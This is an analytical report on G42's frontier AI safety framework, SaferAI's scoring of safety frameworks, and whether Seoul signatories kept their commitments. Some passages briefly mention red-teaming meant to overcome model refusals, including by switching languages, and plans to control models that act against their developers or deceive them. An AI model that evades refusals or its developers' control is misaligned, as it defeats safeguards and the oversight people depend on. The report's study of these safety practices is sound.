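G42 set a threshold for biological weapons but none for chemical ones, and it postponed work on autonomy, the subject closest to evading human oversight. Postponing autonomy is hard to reconcile with paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, because the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the UAE signed, lists chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as severe risks. Private signatories also left gaps. Meta's framework covered chemical, biological and cyber risks but had no threshold for loss of control.

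G42 also wants to develop safeguards for biological design tools, specialised models that help scientists design molecules, though it acknowledges that there has been less research on how to test them and reduce their risks. No other framework mentions these tools in the passages on biological weapons that METR quotes. The tools are relevant to G42's own business, which includes molecular biology.

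### How G42 would test a model

G42 promises to evaluate its models throughout their life but doesn't specify how often. Naver aims to test every quarter, and Microsoft promises a preliminary check at least every six months.

G42 first tests its models on public and in-house benchmarks. If a model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too and can stop testing. If the first round cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs in-depth tests.

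The presumption saves a lot of work for a company whose models trail the leaders. METR groups G42 with Magic as developers that had not yet trained frontier models and would run intensive tests only once they came close. But the presumption depends on how thoroughly someone else tested another model, and it becomes harder to use as the leading models improve. For example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, so trailing it would not show that a model was safe.

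In the in-depth tests, G42 tries to overcome a model's refusals and uses better prompts, extra training and tools to try to bring out everything the model can do. It may also test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, but doesn't commit to doing so. Such tests are sensible because a model might refuse a request in English and answer it in Arabic.

### The eight mitigation levels

A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. G42 sorts these into two scales, each with four mitigation levels. The deployment scale covers safeguards that protect products G42 offers to others against misuse, including jailbreaks. The security scale covers safeguards that protect the model's weights and sensitive data against theft. The table combines the standards that METR quotes with the examples in G42's summary.

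| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, nothing new | Nothing new, and open release is possible |
| 2 | Even a determined person cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. Examples: real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts | Outsiders, including state-sponsored ones, are highly unlikely to get the weights. Examples: access controls, simulated attacks |
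| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated misuse. Examples: red-teaming, phased release | Security resists concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights or key algorithms. Examples: encryption, access only with several people's approval |
| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted misuse backed by states | Security resists concerted, state-backed attempts to steal weights |

Levels 3 and 4 of each scale describe strong safeguards, but G42 has not yet tied them to a capability threshold. It promises to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches one of the existing two, and gives level 3 as an example of what the new threshold would require. The existing thresholds therefore seem to call for level 2. On the security scale, levels 3 and 4 set almost the same standard.

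Level 2 on the deployment scale covers advice on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as fraud, misinformation campaigns and illicit images. But a model that could help only with chemical weapons would not trigger it, because the framework has no chemical threshold. G42 evidently recognizes the chemical weapons risk, since the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform it launched with the framework, rates models on chemistry as well as biology and cybersecurity.

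The security scale also covers open release, which the Technology Innovation Institute has left unexplained. Only level 1 mentions it, and from level 2 upwards G42 must keep the weights from getting out, so it cannot publish them. G42 has therefore told the public roughly when it would stop releasing a model openly. This restriction has some practical importance because Inception has released a large family of open Arabic models.

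### A model that reaches the biological threshold

Suppose G42 trains a new general-purpose model on a large body of scientific text. On the relevant benchmarks, it beats every model known to be safely below the biological threshold, so G42 cannot presume that the new model is below it too. After in-depth tests, evaluators conclude that the model could enable a beginner to develop a biological weapon.

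Someone at G42 then has to accept that the model has reached the threshold. The framework sets no numerical test, so a team that wanted to release the model could argue that the beginner in the trial had too much help, or that a search engine would have done as well. The case would go to the Frontier AI Governance Board, a group of G42 executives who review risk assessments and decisions to escalate. The Executive Leadership Committee, which is above the board, would also hear of it fairly soon, because G42 must update the framework when a model reaches a threshold, and the committee approves all changes. If G42 publishes the new version, as the Seoul commitments require, attentive outsiders could work out that a model had reached a threshold.

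G42 then applies Level 2 safeguards and has to judge whether they work. Its standards include terms such as "reliably" and "highly unlikely" but set no attacker success rate that would count as failure.

G42's framework requires the company to restrict deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use looser phrases, such as "may consider", for steps as drastic as a pause. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, stated in early 2025 that its response "may involve" putting a model on hold.

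A promise of "restricted" deployment is weaker than the Seoul promise not to deploy a model at all if its risks stay above the threshold. G42 could cancel the release, but it could also offer the model to a few vetted customers and call that a restriction. That might be safe enough, but G42 would decide whether it was. Pausing development would still leave the dangerous model on servers that G42 had just found insecure. Anthropic's policy at the time provided for deleting the weights in such a case.

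The rule on restricting and pausing doesn't specify who decides. The governance board "shall oversee all frontier model operations", which may include a veto, but METR quotes no clause granting one. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) describes a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee that approves frontier uses before deployment, and a separate Review Committee that can halt projects "in extreme cases". The frontier committee probably succeeded the governance board, since both have duties to check compliance and plan for incidents.

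### The governance board and its head

Four executives made up the governance board when G42 published the framework:

- Andrew Jackson, Chief Responsible AI Officer, who led it
- Alexander Trafton, Head of Technology Risk
- Martin Edelman, General Counsel
- Adele O'Herlihy, Head of Responsible AI

They oversee the framework, regularly check that G42's most capable models comply with it, investigate possible breaches and prepare a plan for responding to incidents. They refer any serious breach they find to the Executive Leadership Committee.

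G42's announcement names Jackson as both Chief Responsible AI Officer of G42 and chief executive of Inception. Inception built Jais, an Arabic language model, in 2023 with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras. It also built the evaluation suite behind the X-Risks Leaderboard. Jackson therefore headed the company that made the models and wrote tests for them, as well as the board that judged whether the models were safe.

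This is a conflict of interest, though state influence does not explain it. Cohere, a private signatory, gives its chief scientist the final say on whether a product is safe to release. Like the head of a model-building company, a chief scientist is likely to want the company's models to succeed. People who build models also understand them better than most lawyers do. But G42's board had only four members, and the person with the conflict chaired it.

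The overlap seems to have been short. Middle East AI News' *Ex-G42 CAIO joins B Capital* (2026) reports that Jackson moved from Inception to another G42 company, Core42, and became Group Chief AI Officer in May 2025. G42 (2026) still used that title for him around the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and he left for the investment firm B Capital in May. Seats on the governance board are assigned by job title, so a successor could take his place without a change to the framework.

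Edelman's position links the governance board to G42's board of directors. He attended the directors' year-end meeting, which Sheikh Tahnoon chaired, and by March 2026 G42's *Find out more about us, our people, and our vision of AI* listed him as a director and as general counsel of G42's American arm.

The passages that METR quotes give G42's directors no formal role. By contrast, OpenAI's board could overrule management on safety decisions, and Magic promised its directors a quarterly report. Leaving out G42's directors denies the state officials on the board a formal say over releases, but it also excludes Microsoft's president and the co-chief executive of Silver Lake, the directors most likely to object to a broken promise for their own reasons.

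### Reviews, reports and dates

G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. If the count starts on the day of publication, its promises with dates are these:

| Promise | When |
|---|---|
| Set up the governance bodies and basic security, and define the capabilities of concern | By early August 2025 |
| Extend safeguards and monitoring, and run red-teaming exercises | By early February 2026 |
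| Keep improving, adopt new safety technology and work with outsiders | From February 2026 |
| External review of G42's compliance | Every year |
| External review of the framework itself | Every year |
| Public transparency report | Every year |

A model that reached the biological threshold in the spring of 2025 would have done so before the deadline for even the basic security measures. G42 would still have had to pause the model's development if security was inadequate, so the schedule does not contradict the rule. But for six months the rule would have depended on a governance structure that G42 was still building.

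In its announcement, G42 promised annual external reviews to ensure that it complies with the framework. METR quotes a clause under which outsiders also review each year whether the framework is adequate and how G42's practices compare with industry standards. A company can comply fully with a weak framework, so passing the first review would mean little without the second.

The review's credibility also depends on who conducts it, and the announcement does not name a reviewer. METR and SaferAI know the document well but would be reviewing their own advice. Another candidate is the Responsible AI Future Foundation, an Abu Dhabi research institute that G42 set up with Microsoft and a local university. G42 describes it as independent of its founders, but Jackson helped found it. A review by a foreign auditor that had no part in the drafting would be more convincing.

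G42 also promises internal audits. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), it will write transparency reports for its own use in addition to the public one, which is meant to share "key safety insights and risk assessments". Because the public report is annual, it can come out long after a model does, whereas Amazon promised to publish its safety evaluation of each frontier model at launch.

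The governance board must investigate reports of possible non-compliance, so staff have somewhere to take a concern. In February 2025, an Inception employee worried about one of the company's models would have taken that concern to a board led by Inception's chief executive. The October 2025 report made a new Executive Council responsible for giving staff incentives to raise concerns, which suggests that G42 thought this could be improved.

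### Governments and shareholders

METR quotes a clause in which G42 promises to engage with government agencies and regulators to help shape standards for frontier AI. The clause does not cover particular models. METR's extracts from G42 include no equivalent of Anthropic's promise to notify the US government. Neither those extracts nor G42's summary names a UAE body that could overrule the governance board.

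A formal duty to inform the UAE's government would add little, because Sheikh Tahnoon could ask for any test result as G42's chairman. The rule on restricting deployment binds G42's executives, but they also approve changes to the framework, and the directors can presumably replace them. If Sheikh Tahnoon or a large shareholder were determined to release a model that the governance board thought too dangerous, either could therefore have the rule rewritten instead of breaking it. Under the Seoul commitments, G42 would then have to explain the change publicly.

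Private signatories can also change their frameworks. Changes to Anthropic's policy needed approval from its directors, who first had to consult a separate trust, and Magic's directors had to take advice from outside experts before raising its thresholds. METR quotes no similar requirement for G42. Its governance board proposes changes and its Executive Leadership Committee approves them, so management handles both steps.

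The security levels do not help with this problem either. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to stop even state-backed theft, but Abu Dhabi's leaders would have no need to steal weights from a company that one of them chairs. Requiring several people to approve access, one of the level 3 measures, would stop a single manager from secretly copying a model, but not an instruction from the top that all the approvers obeyed.

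The October 2025 report is more explicit about the company's owners. The Executive Council, now G42's highest body for responsible AI, gets its authority from the chief executive. It reports to the board of directors and, "as required", to shareholders. These reports could inform both Microsoft and Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi government's investment company, although G42 does not specify who can require one. G42 also describes its Review Committee as independent and free of conflicts with any team in the group. This protects the committee from the developers whose models it examines, but not from the chief executive or the directors.

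## How G42's framework scores against those of private signatories

SaferAI, a risk-rating group, gave G42's safety framework 24% in the most detailed comparison of such documents. G42 ranked third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of nine other private signatories. But it ranked that high because of its promises on governance, and SaferAI had helped write the framework.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

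Stelling and colleagues published SaferAI's study in December 2025 and later revised it. They compared the frameworks of all twelve signatories that had published one, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria have different weights and fall under four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** finding dangers, including unexpected ones, and working out how they could lead to harm
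- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** deciding how much risk is acceptable, and which signs would show that a model has become too dangerous or a safeguard too weak
- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that both keep working
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company reports

The scorers gave each framework a mark from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework that ignores the subject gets 0%, one that covers it in decent detail but with important gaps gets 50%, and only an exemplary one gets 100%. Firm promises earn more than optional ones. One researcher marked governance, another marked everything else, and two more checked the marks for consistency. The scorers published their reasons, with quotations, so anyone can dispute a particular mark.

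The ratings counted only each company's written framework. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, had used all public documents. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported that SaferAI found inadequate risk management at OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The newer rule is fairer to small companies, which publish less, but under it a careless company with a well-written framework will outscore a careful one with a thin framework.

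### The results

The last column is a recalculation that leaves out governance and averages the other three dimensions.

| Signatory | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 (state-linked) | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 20% |
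| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 16% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 17% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

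All the scores are low, with a median of 18%, partly because the criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has reached. A framework that combined the twelve documents' best answers to each criterion would have scored 54%.

G42 scored much higher than Magic, Naver and Cohere, the private signatories most like it. Like G42, these three were some way behind the leading developers, and none of them scored above 11%. The eleven private signatories averaged about 19%. G42's links to Abu Dhabi's leadership did not produce a weaker framework, at least on paper.

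The comparison leaves out signatories that published no framework, including the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. If every signatory without a scored framework got zero, the three state-tied signatories would average 8% and the seventeen private ones 12%.

### Third place rests on governance

Without the governance dimension, G42 falls from third to fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, though its score of 20% is still above the median of about 16%. Leaving out any one of the other three dimensions instead would keep it third.

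G42's scores in the other dimensions are mixed. In risk identification, it got 25% for its coverage of known risks because the framework monitors only biological and cyber threats. It got 7% for its process for discovering unknown risks, though no signatory scored above 10%.

In risk analysis, G42 scored 90%, the highest mark in the study, for describing what its security must achieve at each mitigation level. But it scored only 10% for measurable thresholds. Its framework names public benchmarks for biology and hacking but gives no scores that would trigger stronger safeguards.

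In risk treatment, G42 scored 50% for describing its safeguards against misuse and 0% for evidence that they would be good enough. It scored 2% for plans to control a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Private signatories also scored low on these plans. OpenAI had the highest score among them, at 30%, and the median across all twelve frameworks was 6%.

Governance is probably the easiest score to raise by writing a better document. Stelling and colleagues point out that risk committees and audits have a long history in banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas measuring the risk from an advanced AI model may require methods that nobody has invented. A company can therefore promise a committee and a yearly audit without solving any research problem. They also suggest that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face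 less pressure to carry them out. That could well apply to G42, which had not trained a frontier model when it published its framework.

### Inside the governance score

Governance has six parts. The table compares G42's marks with those of the two signatories ahead of it and the one just behind.

| Part of governance | Weight | G42 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 54% | 44% | 28% | 30% |
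| Advice and challenge to management | 20% | 25% | 39% | 48% | 21% |
| Audit | 20% | 58% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Oversight from above management | 20% | 0% | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Risk culture | 10% | 47% | 63% | 20% | 3% |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 72% | 53% | 33% |

Two criteria matter most to G42's position. It scored 90% for its management risk committee, the Frontier AI Governance Board, while no other signatory scored more than 25%. It also scored 90% for promising annual external audits, ahead of Anthropic's 75%. The two criteria make up about 4% of the study's total weight. With Google DeepMind's scores on them, 0% and 10%, G42's total would have been about 21%, roughly level with Meta and Google DeepMind.

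G42's other strong marks include 75% for its rules on when a model may go ahead and 50% for reporting risks to senior management. The 50% reflects G42's promise to report test results for its most advanced models to the governance board and the Executive Leadership Committee at least every six months, which is the closest it comes to a fixed schedule for testing. G42 scored zero for naming an executive responsible for each risk, because its framework names none.

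G42's worst result is for oversight. It scored 0% both for having a board committee that oversees decisions about risk and for having a body outside the board that does so. OpenAI and Naver each got 90% on the first criterion, and Anthropic got 75% on the second for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of the other eight private signatories scored more than 5% for oversight as a whole.

### Why oversight matters more at G42

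G42's framework protects safety decisions from people lower down in the company better than from people at the top. The governance board could stop a product team in a hurry, but probably not Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs the company's board of directors.

If the governance board found that a new model had reached the biological threshold and that its safeguards did not work, the framework would require G42 to restrict the release, even if the chairman wanted the model for a government service. If the executives gave way to the chairman and released it anyway, nobody outside the company would have a formal right to object or even to know. Under the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored, the company's trust would have received the decision and the supporting safety reports before release. That right did not include a veto, but somebody outside management would have known in time to protest.

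The two oversight criteria work differently at a state-linked company. If G42 had set up a board committee on AI risk, it could have earned up to 90% even with Sheikh Tahnoon as chair, because the score does not depend on who the directors are. Directors at a private company can protect safety rules from an impatient chief executive, but at G42 a board committee would also give Abu Dhabi's officials a formal say. It is therefore hard to judge whether G42's lack of a board committee is a weakness, but its lack of any oversight body outside the board clearly is.

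The mark for sharing information has a similar problem. G42 got 90%, partly because it promises to give the UAE government more detail about its framework than it gives the public. Abu Dhabi officials already sit on G42's board, so the promise adds little for them, though it might help federal agencies that have no seat there.

Annual audits are G42's best substitute for outside oversight. An auditor could discover that someone had overridden the governance board, but perhaps only months after the release. The audit clause that Stelling and colleagues quote contains no promise to publish the findings. None of the twelve signatories promised to let outside evaluators report on its models without interference.

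Some private companies have a similar weakness, since a founder with voting control could also overrule the safety staff. Meta and xAI both scored 0% for oversight. But if a private owner breaks a safety rule, a government that doesn't own or run the company can still respond, whereas G42's chairman helps lead the government that would have to respond to G42.

Oversight makes up only 5% of the total score, so it hardly affects the ranking. A perfect mark for oversight would have raised G42's score from 24% to 29%, leaving it in third place.

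### SaferAI's part in writing the framework

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework but do not specify which parts. G42 did best on governance, which is one of the parts it credits its advisers with shaping.

SaferAI's advice could have raised G42's score even if SaferAI marked the framework fairly. The criteria come from a February 2025 paper by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues, and G42 published its framework the same month. Advisers who believe that every developer needs a risk committee and outside audits will naturally recommend both, and will later give higher marks to companies that have them. G42's advantage over Naver or Cohere would then partly reflect who advised it.

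Generous marking is easier to check, because the reasons are public. Three of G42's marks look questionable:

| Criterion | G42's mark | Reason for doubt | Effect on G42's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts validate the risk analysis | 50% | The experts were METR and SaferAI itself | 1 point if the mark were 0% |
| External audits | 90% | Anthropic got 75% because its reviews covered only compliance, and G42's audits also "verify compliance" | 0.4 points if the mark were 75% |
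| Staff can safely report concerns | 90% | OpenAI got 25% for lack of protection against retaliation, and the quoted G42 passages promise anonymity but no such protection | 0.5 points if the mark were 25% |

G42's separate promise of a yearly outside review of the framework itself might justify its mark for audits. The credit for consulting SaferAI is harder to justify, because SaferAI is the scorers' own organisation.

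Correcting all three marks would lower G42's total to about 22%, still slightly ahead of Meta. The scorers were also strict with G42 in places. They gave it 25% for its policy on pausing development and gave xAI 50%, although G42's rule is that development "must be paused" and xAI promised only that it "may" shut a system down. They marked G42 down because its framework calls only for restrictions when a released product has weak safeguards, and has no procedure for withdrawing a model. Giving G42 the same mark as xAI would add 0.8 points to its total.

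Raising the score on a criterion of average weight by one step, from 25% to 50%, adds about 0.4 points to the total. If the scorers were one step too generous to G42 on about eight criteria, its true score would be no better than Meta's. They would have had to be too generous by the same amount on about sixteen for it to be no better than the median. It is therefore fairly safe to say that G42's framework is better than a typical private signatory's, at least by SaferAI's criteria, but its third place is much less certain.

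### Replaced versions and unseen conduct

The ranking was partly out of date by early 2026 because Anthropic had replaced the May 2025 policy that SaferAI scored and Microsoft had issued a new framework. Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the study, so SaferAI scored the new versions, which did worse on several criteria. G42's framework still seems to be current.

Nobody has published a new ranking by the same method, and the replacement frameworks could move private signatories up or down. Anthropic's new version drops the promise to pause unilaterally, but losing all its credit for the policy on pausing would lower its score by only about 1.6 points, because that criterion makes up just over 3% of the total.

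Promising to stop is central to the Seoul commitments, but the criterion for it has a small weight in the total score. G42 scored 25% on this criterion, the same as Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Magic, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50%. For readers who mainly want to know which signatories have promised to stop, this score is more useful than the total.

The study also can't show whether any company keeps its promises. G42 got 90% for its risk committee because its framework describes one, whether or not the committee has ever met. The same applies to the audits the framework describes.

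G42's score could also be too low, because the company has rules outside the framework. Its October 2025 transparency report covers a policy on generative AI, risk assessments before development begins, and repositories for tracking risks, none of which counted toward the score. G42 might also have earned some credit for oversight if the framework had included the Executive Council, which reports to the directors. Still, the Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks, so it is reasonable to judge them on those documents.

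### Other assessments of G42

No other group seems to have scored G42's framework in comparable detail. METR, which also advised G42, gives no marks in its comparison. The Midas Project, which had no known part in the drafting, included G42 in its February 2025 grades. No signatory's grade was above a B-, so G42's was B- or lower, but the quality of the framework was only part of what the grades measured.

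The Future of Life Institute did not include G42 among the eight companies it graded in December 2025. Its top three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the first two match SaferAI's ranking. The institute's index also counts factors beyond written frameworks, such as safety research and what companies disclose about their models. Stelling and colleagues say this is why Google DeepMind does better there than in their own study, where Meta is slightly ahead of it. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

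A broader assessment of this kind could raise or lower G42's standing considerably, because it would give less weight to the company's framework and more to its safety research, published test results and conduct since February 2025.

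## Whether G42 and private signatories kept their promises

G42 published the transparency report it had promised. But there is no public proof that an outside auditor has checked its compliance, and the leaderboard it launched to measure dangerous abilities is no longer publicly visible. The larger private signatories have published much more about their models, but four of them have weakened their promises to stop developing or deploying models if the risks are too high. Laws in California and the European Union now require safety frameworks from some private signatories, though neither seems to require one from G42.

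If G42 promised to publish a document and no copy is public, it is late or has broken the promise. If a promised audit isn't public, G42 may still have kept its promise, because it never promised to publish the findings and the auditor may have reported privately.

### G42's record since February 2025

The table compares G42's promises with the public evidence up to early December 2026. The annual deadlines count from the framework's publication in February 2025.

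| Promise | Due | Public evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transparency report | February 2026 | Published October 2025 | Kept |
| Second transparency report | October 2026, a year after the first | None known | Probably late |
| External review of compliance | February 2026 | None known | Unclear |
| External review of the framework | February 2026 | None known | Unclear |
| Governance bodies | August 2025 | Described in October 2025 | Kept, perhaps late |
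| Red-teaming | February 2026 | Described, without results | Probably kept |
| Public leaderboard of dangerous abilities | Launched February 2025 | Launch notices, no visible results | Seems to have lapsed |
| Revised framework | No date | None known | Not broken |

G42's *Publications* page dates the transparency report to 7 October 2025. G42 had promised to share risk assessments. The report explains how the company assesses risks and who approves a project, but it does not assess any named model or give test results on biology or hacking. It also repeats G42's mistaken claim that the framework sets a threshold for autonomous decision-making. One of its few figures is that 92% of full-time staff had completed basic training on AI risks, ethics and the EU's AI Act. G42 kept its promise to publish, but outsiders can learn little from the report about how dangerous its models are.

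G42 wrote that it intended to update the report every year. Its publications page listed one edition in February 2026, and no second edition is publicly known. The page may be incomplete, since G42 also takes credit for a "Responsible AI Compendium" that the page does not list. Two private signatories, Microsoft and Google, have kept up their annual reports. Microsoft published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), and *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) announced Google's in February.

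It is harder to judge whether G42 has had an external audit. In October 2025 it still wrote that it "will conduct annual external governance audits", and no auditor's name, date or finding has become public since. An audit could have taken place privately. But G42 announced its framework in a press release and would have had good reason to announce a clean audit too, so the lack of an announcement is slight evidence that no audit has taken place or that the result was unflattering.

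The governance bodies exist, at least formally. G42 said its Executive Council had agreed terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests the council had not yet started work two months after the deadline. G42's framework promised anonymity to staff who report concerns but did not protect them from retaliation. The company now has a non-retaliation policy and an anonymous hotline run by an outside firm.

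Business leaders at G42 can ask for advance approval to depart from the company's responsible AI policy, sometimes for a limited period. G42 does not say whether such exceptions could cover the framework's rules on restricting or pausing a model.

The X-Risks Leaderboard was supposed to put the framework into practice. Notices of its launch are easy to find, but a working page with results is not. G42 left it out of the October 2025 report, even though that report has a case study on the company's other public evaluations. One of those, AraGen, rates the quality of models' Arabic, and G42's partners still used it in *Jais 2*, the August 2026 technical report on their Arabic models. AraGen, which helps to market G42's models, has therefore lasted longer than the X-Risks Leaderboard, which could make them look bad.

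The company has done better on its promise to work with others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the industry reviewers. In July 2026 it joined an alliance on open and secure AI started by Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Neither step shows much about how G42 tests its own models.

### The release of Jais 3

G42's newest models are the best test of whether it applies its framework. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report from November, presents six open-weights models of up to 375 billion parameters. The developers are an Abu Dhabi university, the chip company Cerebras and Inception42, which appears to be G42's model-building company under a new name. The models can plan multi-step tasks, search the web and use a command line while talking to the user in Arabic.

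If G42 applied its framework to Jais 3, it must have found or presumed that the models were below both the biological and the cyber threshold, because they were released openly. That could easily be right. The developers adapted Jais 3 from K2 Horizon, a family of models that the same university had already released openly, so the underlying abilities were already available to anyone who wanted them.

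There are still reasons to want the reasoning made public. Command-line skills are useful for hacking, and good Arabic could help people who would struggle with an English model. The developers cite research showing that even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safety. They also released copies of each model from every stage of training, including some from before they had finished shaping its behaviour.

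Both Jais reports have a safety section, but neither has a heading for tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A short test could still appear under a more general heading. G42 might also argue that Jais 3 is not its model, and that the framework therefore does not apply, because the university is listed first among the developers. G42 could resolve the question with one public paragraph explaining which tests it ran or why it needed none.

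This lack of disclosure is common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that transparency about large models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

### Private signatories that published late

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and tests. The Seoul commitments list public reporting of abilities and limitations among the practices that signatories will implement. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI on safety, said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results.

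xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It identifies the model's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern and puts it significantly above the level of human experts. xAI had therefore sold access to the model for six weeks before telling the public about the most worrying result. It finished its safety framework on the same day, more than three months after the date it had set itself in a draft.

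Google was also late, publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. It explained the delay by saying the first version was experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Calling the model experimental is a weak excuse, since people could already use it, but the delay was short and the testing seems to have been real.

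### Private signatories that weakened their frameworks

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew sixfold, and after every three months of further fine-tuning. The February 2025 version replaced these intervals with an intention to test the most powerful models "regularly". Google presented the revision as an improvement, emphasising its new security recommendations and an approach to models that deceive their developers. These were real additions, but they don't explain why Google dropped the schedule. G42's written promise to report test results to its executives at least every six months is now firmer than Google's.

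Anthropic narrowed a security standard about a week before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The standard required protection against most attempts to steal the weights of models that might help beginners make biological weapons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR's *Published company policies* lists in May 2025, no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

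Anthropic's reason was that this level of security was not meant to stop such sophisticated insiders, and it said it would keep strengthening its protections. This makes some sense, because trusted insiders are among the hardest thieves to guard against. But the timing suggests that the company could not have met the old wording by the launch date. It published the change, so it probably stayed within the Seoul commitments.

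The more serious change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals instead. It revised the new policy several times in the following months.

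The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and keeps overall risk from rising much. The institute's reviewers called the trend a "moving goalpost".

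These changes are hard to reconcile with the promise to stop in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which has no exception for competitors. A company may revise its own framework, but not the pledge. These companies have withdrawn the promise, but no private signatory is known to have released a model that it had itself judged to be above its limits.

According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each of these three leading developers would stop only if several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. None has defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

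*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. G42's rule for skipping in-depth tests also relies on competitors, but its framework does not let it relax safeguards because a competitor has done so.

### Promises that private signatories kept

Private signatories have also acted on their frameworks when doing so was to their disadvantage. Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks online, as having high capability in biology.

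The most expensive example came in 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos system from the general public. Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws and write working attacks on its own, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. This was close to what signatories promised in paragraph IV, though Anthropic had just removed the unconditional pause from its policy.

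Others made smaller improvements. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Meta published more detail on how its models could cause harm. It also rewards outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

G42 has no comparable record of keeping or breaking its promises under pressure. As far as outsiders can tell, none of its models has come near a threshold, so its rule on pausing has never required it to give anything up. That is partly why its record looks cleaner than Anthropic's.

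### Whether the law reaches G42

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) turned a promise like the one in Seoul into a legal duty. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also bans false or misleading statements about compliance. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

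SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework, and Anthropic's new policy took effect after the law did. But California's attorney general can now seek penalties if a developer does not follow the framework it has published.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model's provider must assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice asks providers to give the European Commission their safety frameworks but does not always require them to publish the full text, which may be why Mistral could sign it without having a public framework. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

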